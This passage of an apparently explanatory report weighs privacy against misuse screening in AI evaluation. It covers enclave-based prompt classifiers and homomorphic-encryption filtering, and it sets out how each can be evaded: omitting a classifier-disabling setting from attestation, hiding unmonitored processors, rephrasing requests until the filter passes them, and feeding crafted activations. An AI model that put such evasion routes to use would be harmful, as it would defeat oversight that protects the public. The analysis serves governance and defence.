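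Encrypted splitting would suit an evaluation in which the evaluator doesn't trust any chip maker or cloud provider with its questions and the developer's early layers are already public. A national security agency's test of a small classifier might be one example.

### Private prompts and harmful use

Encryption that hides an evaluator's prompts from the provider also hides the prompts of people who want to commit crimes. A provider that can't read prompts can't notice that someone is asking for help with a weapon, refuse the request or close the account. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes people who conclude that private AI services should be banned and see the loss of privacy as a "freedom tax" for safety.

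The case for privacy is that a system that can screen everyone's conversations can also be used to spy on them. People tell language models about their health, their work and their legal troubles, and a government or an employee could misuse records of these conversations. Bluemke and colleagues give the example of a therapy app, whose owner needs to check that the model's advice is acceptable without reading what patients tell it.

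Gloria Z proposes to screen prompts inside the enclave. The approved software would pass every prompt through a safety classifier before the model could answer. It would send flagged conversations to a second private system, which would decide what to do under its own privacy rules. Only summary facts about each run, such as the computing power it used, would go into a log that nobody could alter unnoticed. Auditors would read the software and check the attestation without reading any conversations. They could use the same checks to verify that a government isn't using the system for surveillance.

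This is the most promising answer to the dilemma because inspectors check the code that handles people's conversations instead of the conversations themselves. But it depends on the hardware and on a fingerprint that covers everything relevant. If the fingerprint omits a setting that turns off the classifier, an operator can disable screening and still pass the check.

The operator could also start a second, unmonitored machine. Attestation covers only one machine, so it can't show that no others exist. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 graphics processors, each performing 10^15 operations per second. If the operator hid 1% of them, the hidden processors would perform 10^24 operations in about 116 days, enough to reach the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. To find hidden machines, inspectors would need other evidence, such as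 power use and network traffic.

Homomorphic encryption allows a more limited form of screening. The server could run a classifier on the ciphertext to obtain an encrypted number s, close to 1 for an acceptable prompt and close to 0 for a harmful one, and multiply the answer by s. But that isn't enough. If the scores are (4, 1) and s is 0.01, the client decrypts (0.04, 0.01) and can still see that the first score is higher. The server would have to return

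s × scores + (1 − s) × r

where r is a fresh list of large random numbers. With r = (−20, 35) and s = 0.01, the client gets about (−19.8, 34.7), which hides the answer. With s = 0.999 it gets about (3.98, 1.03), which is close to the true scores.

The classifier would use additional levels. The provider would never find out that the classifier had blocked anything, so it couldn't suspend an account or warn anyone, and a persistent client could rephrase its request until an answer came through. In a split network, the client could also send activations that correspond to no real text, which the classifier might misjudge.

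Prompts that test whether a model will help with a chemical weapon look like misuse, so a working filter will block them. An evaluator that wants to test the model without the filter needs an exemption, which lets the developer identify the evaluator. With encryption alone, the developer could then serve the evaluator a safer model. In an enclave, the evaluator can check that its session uses the same weights as everyone else's, with only the filter removed.
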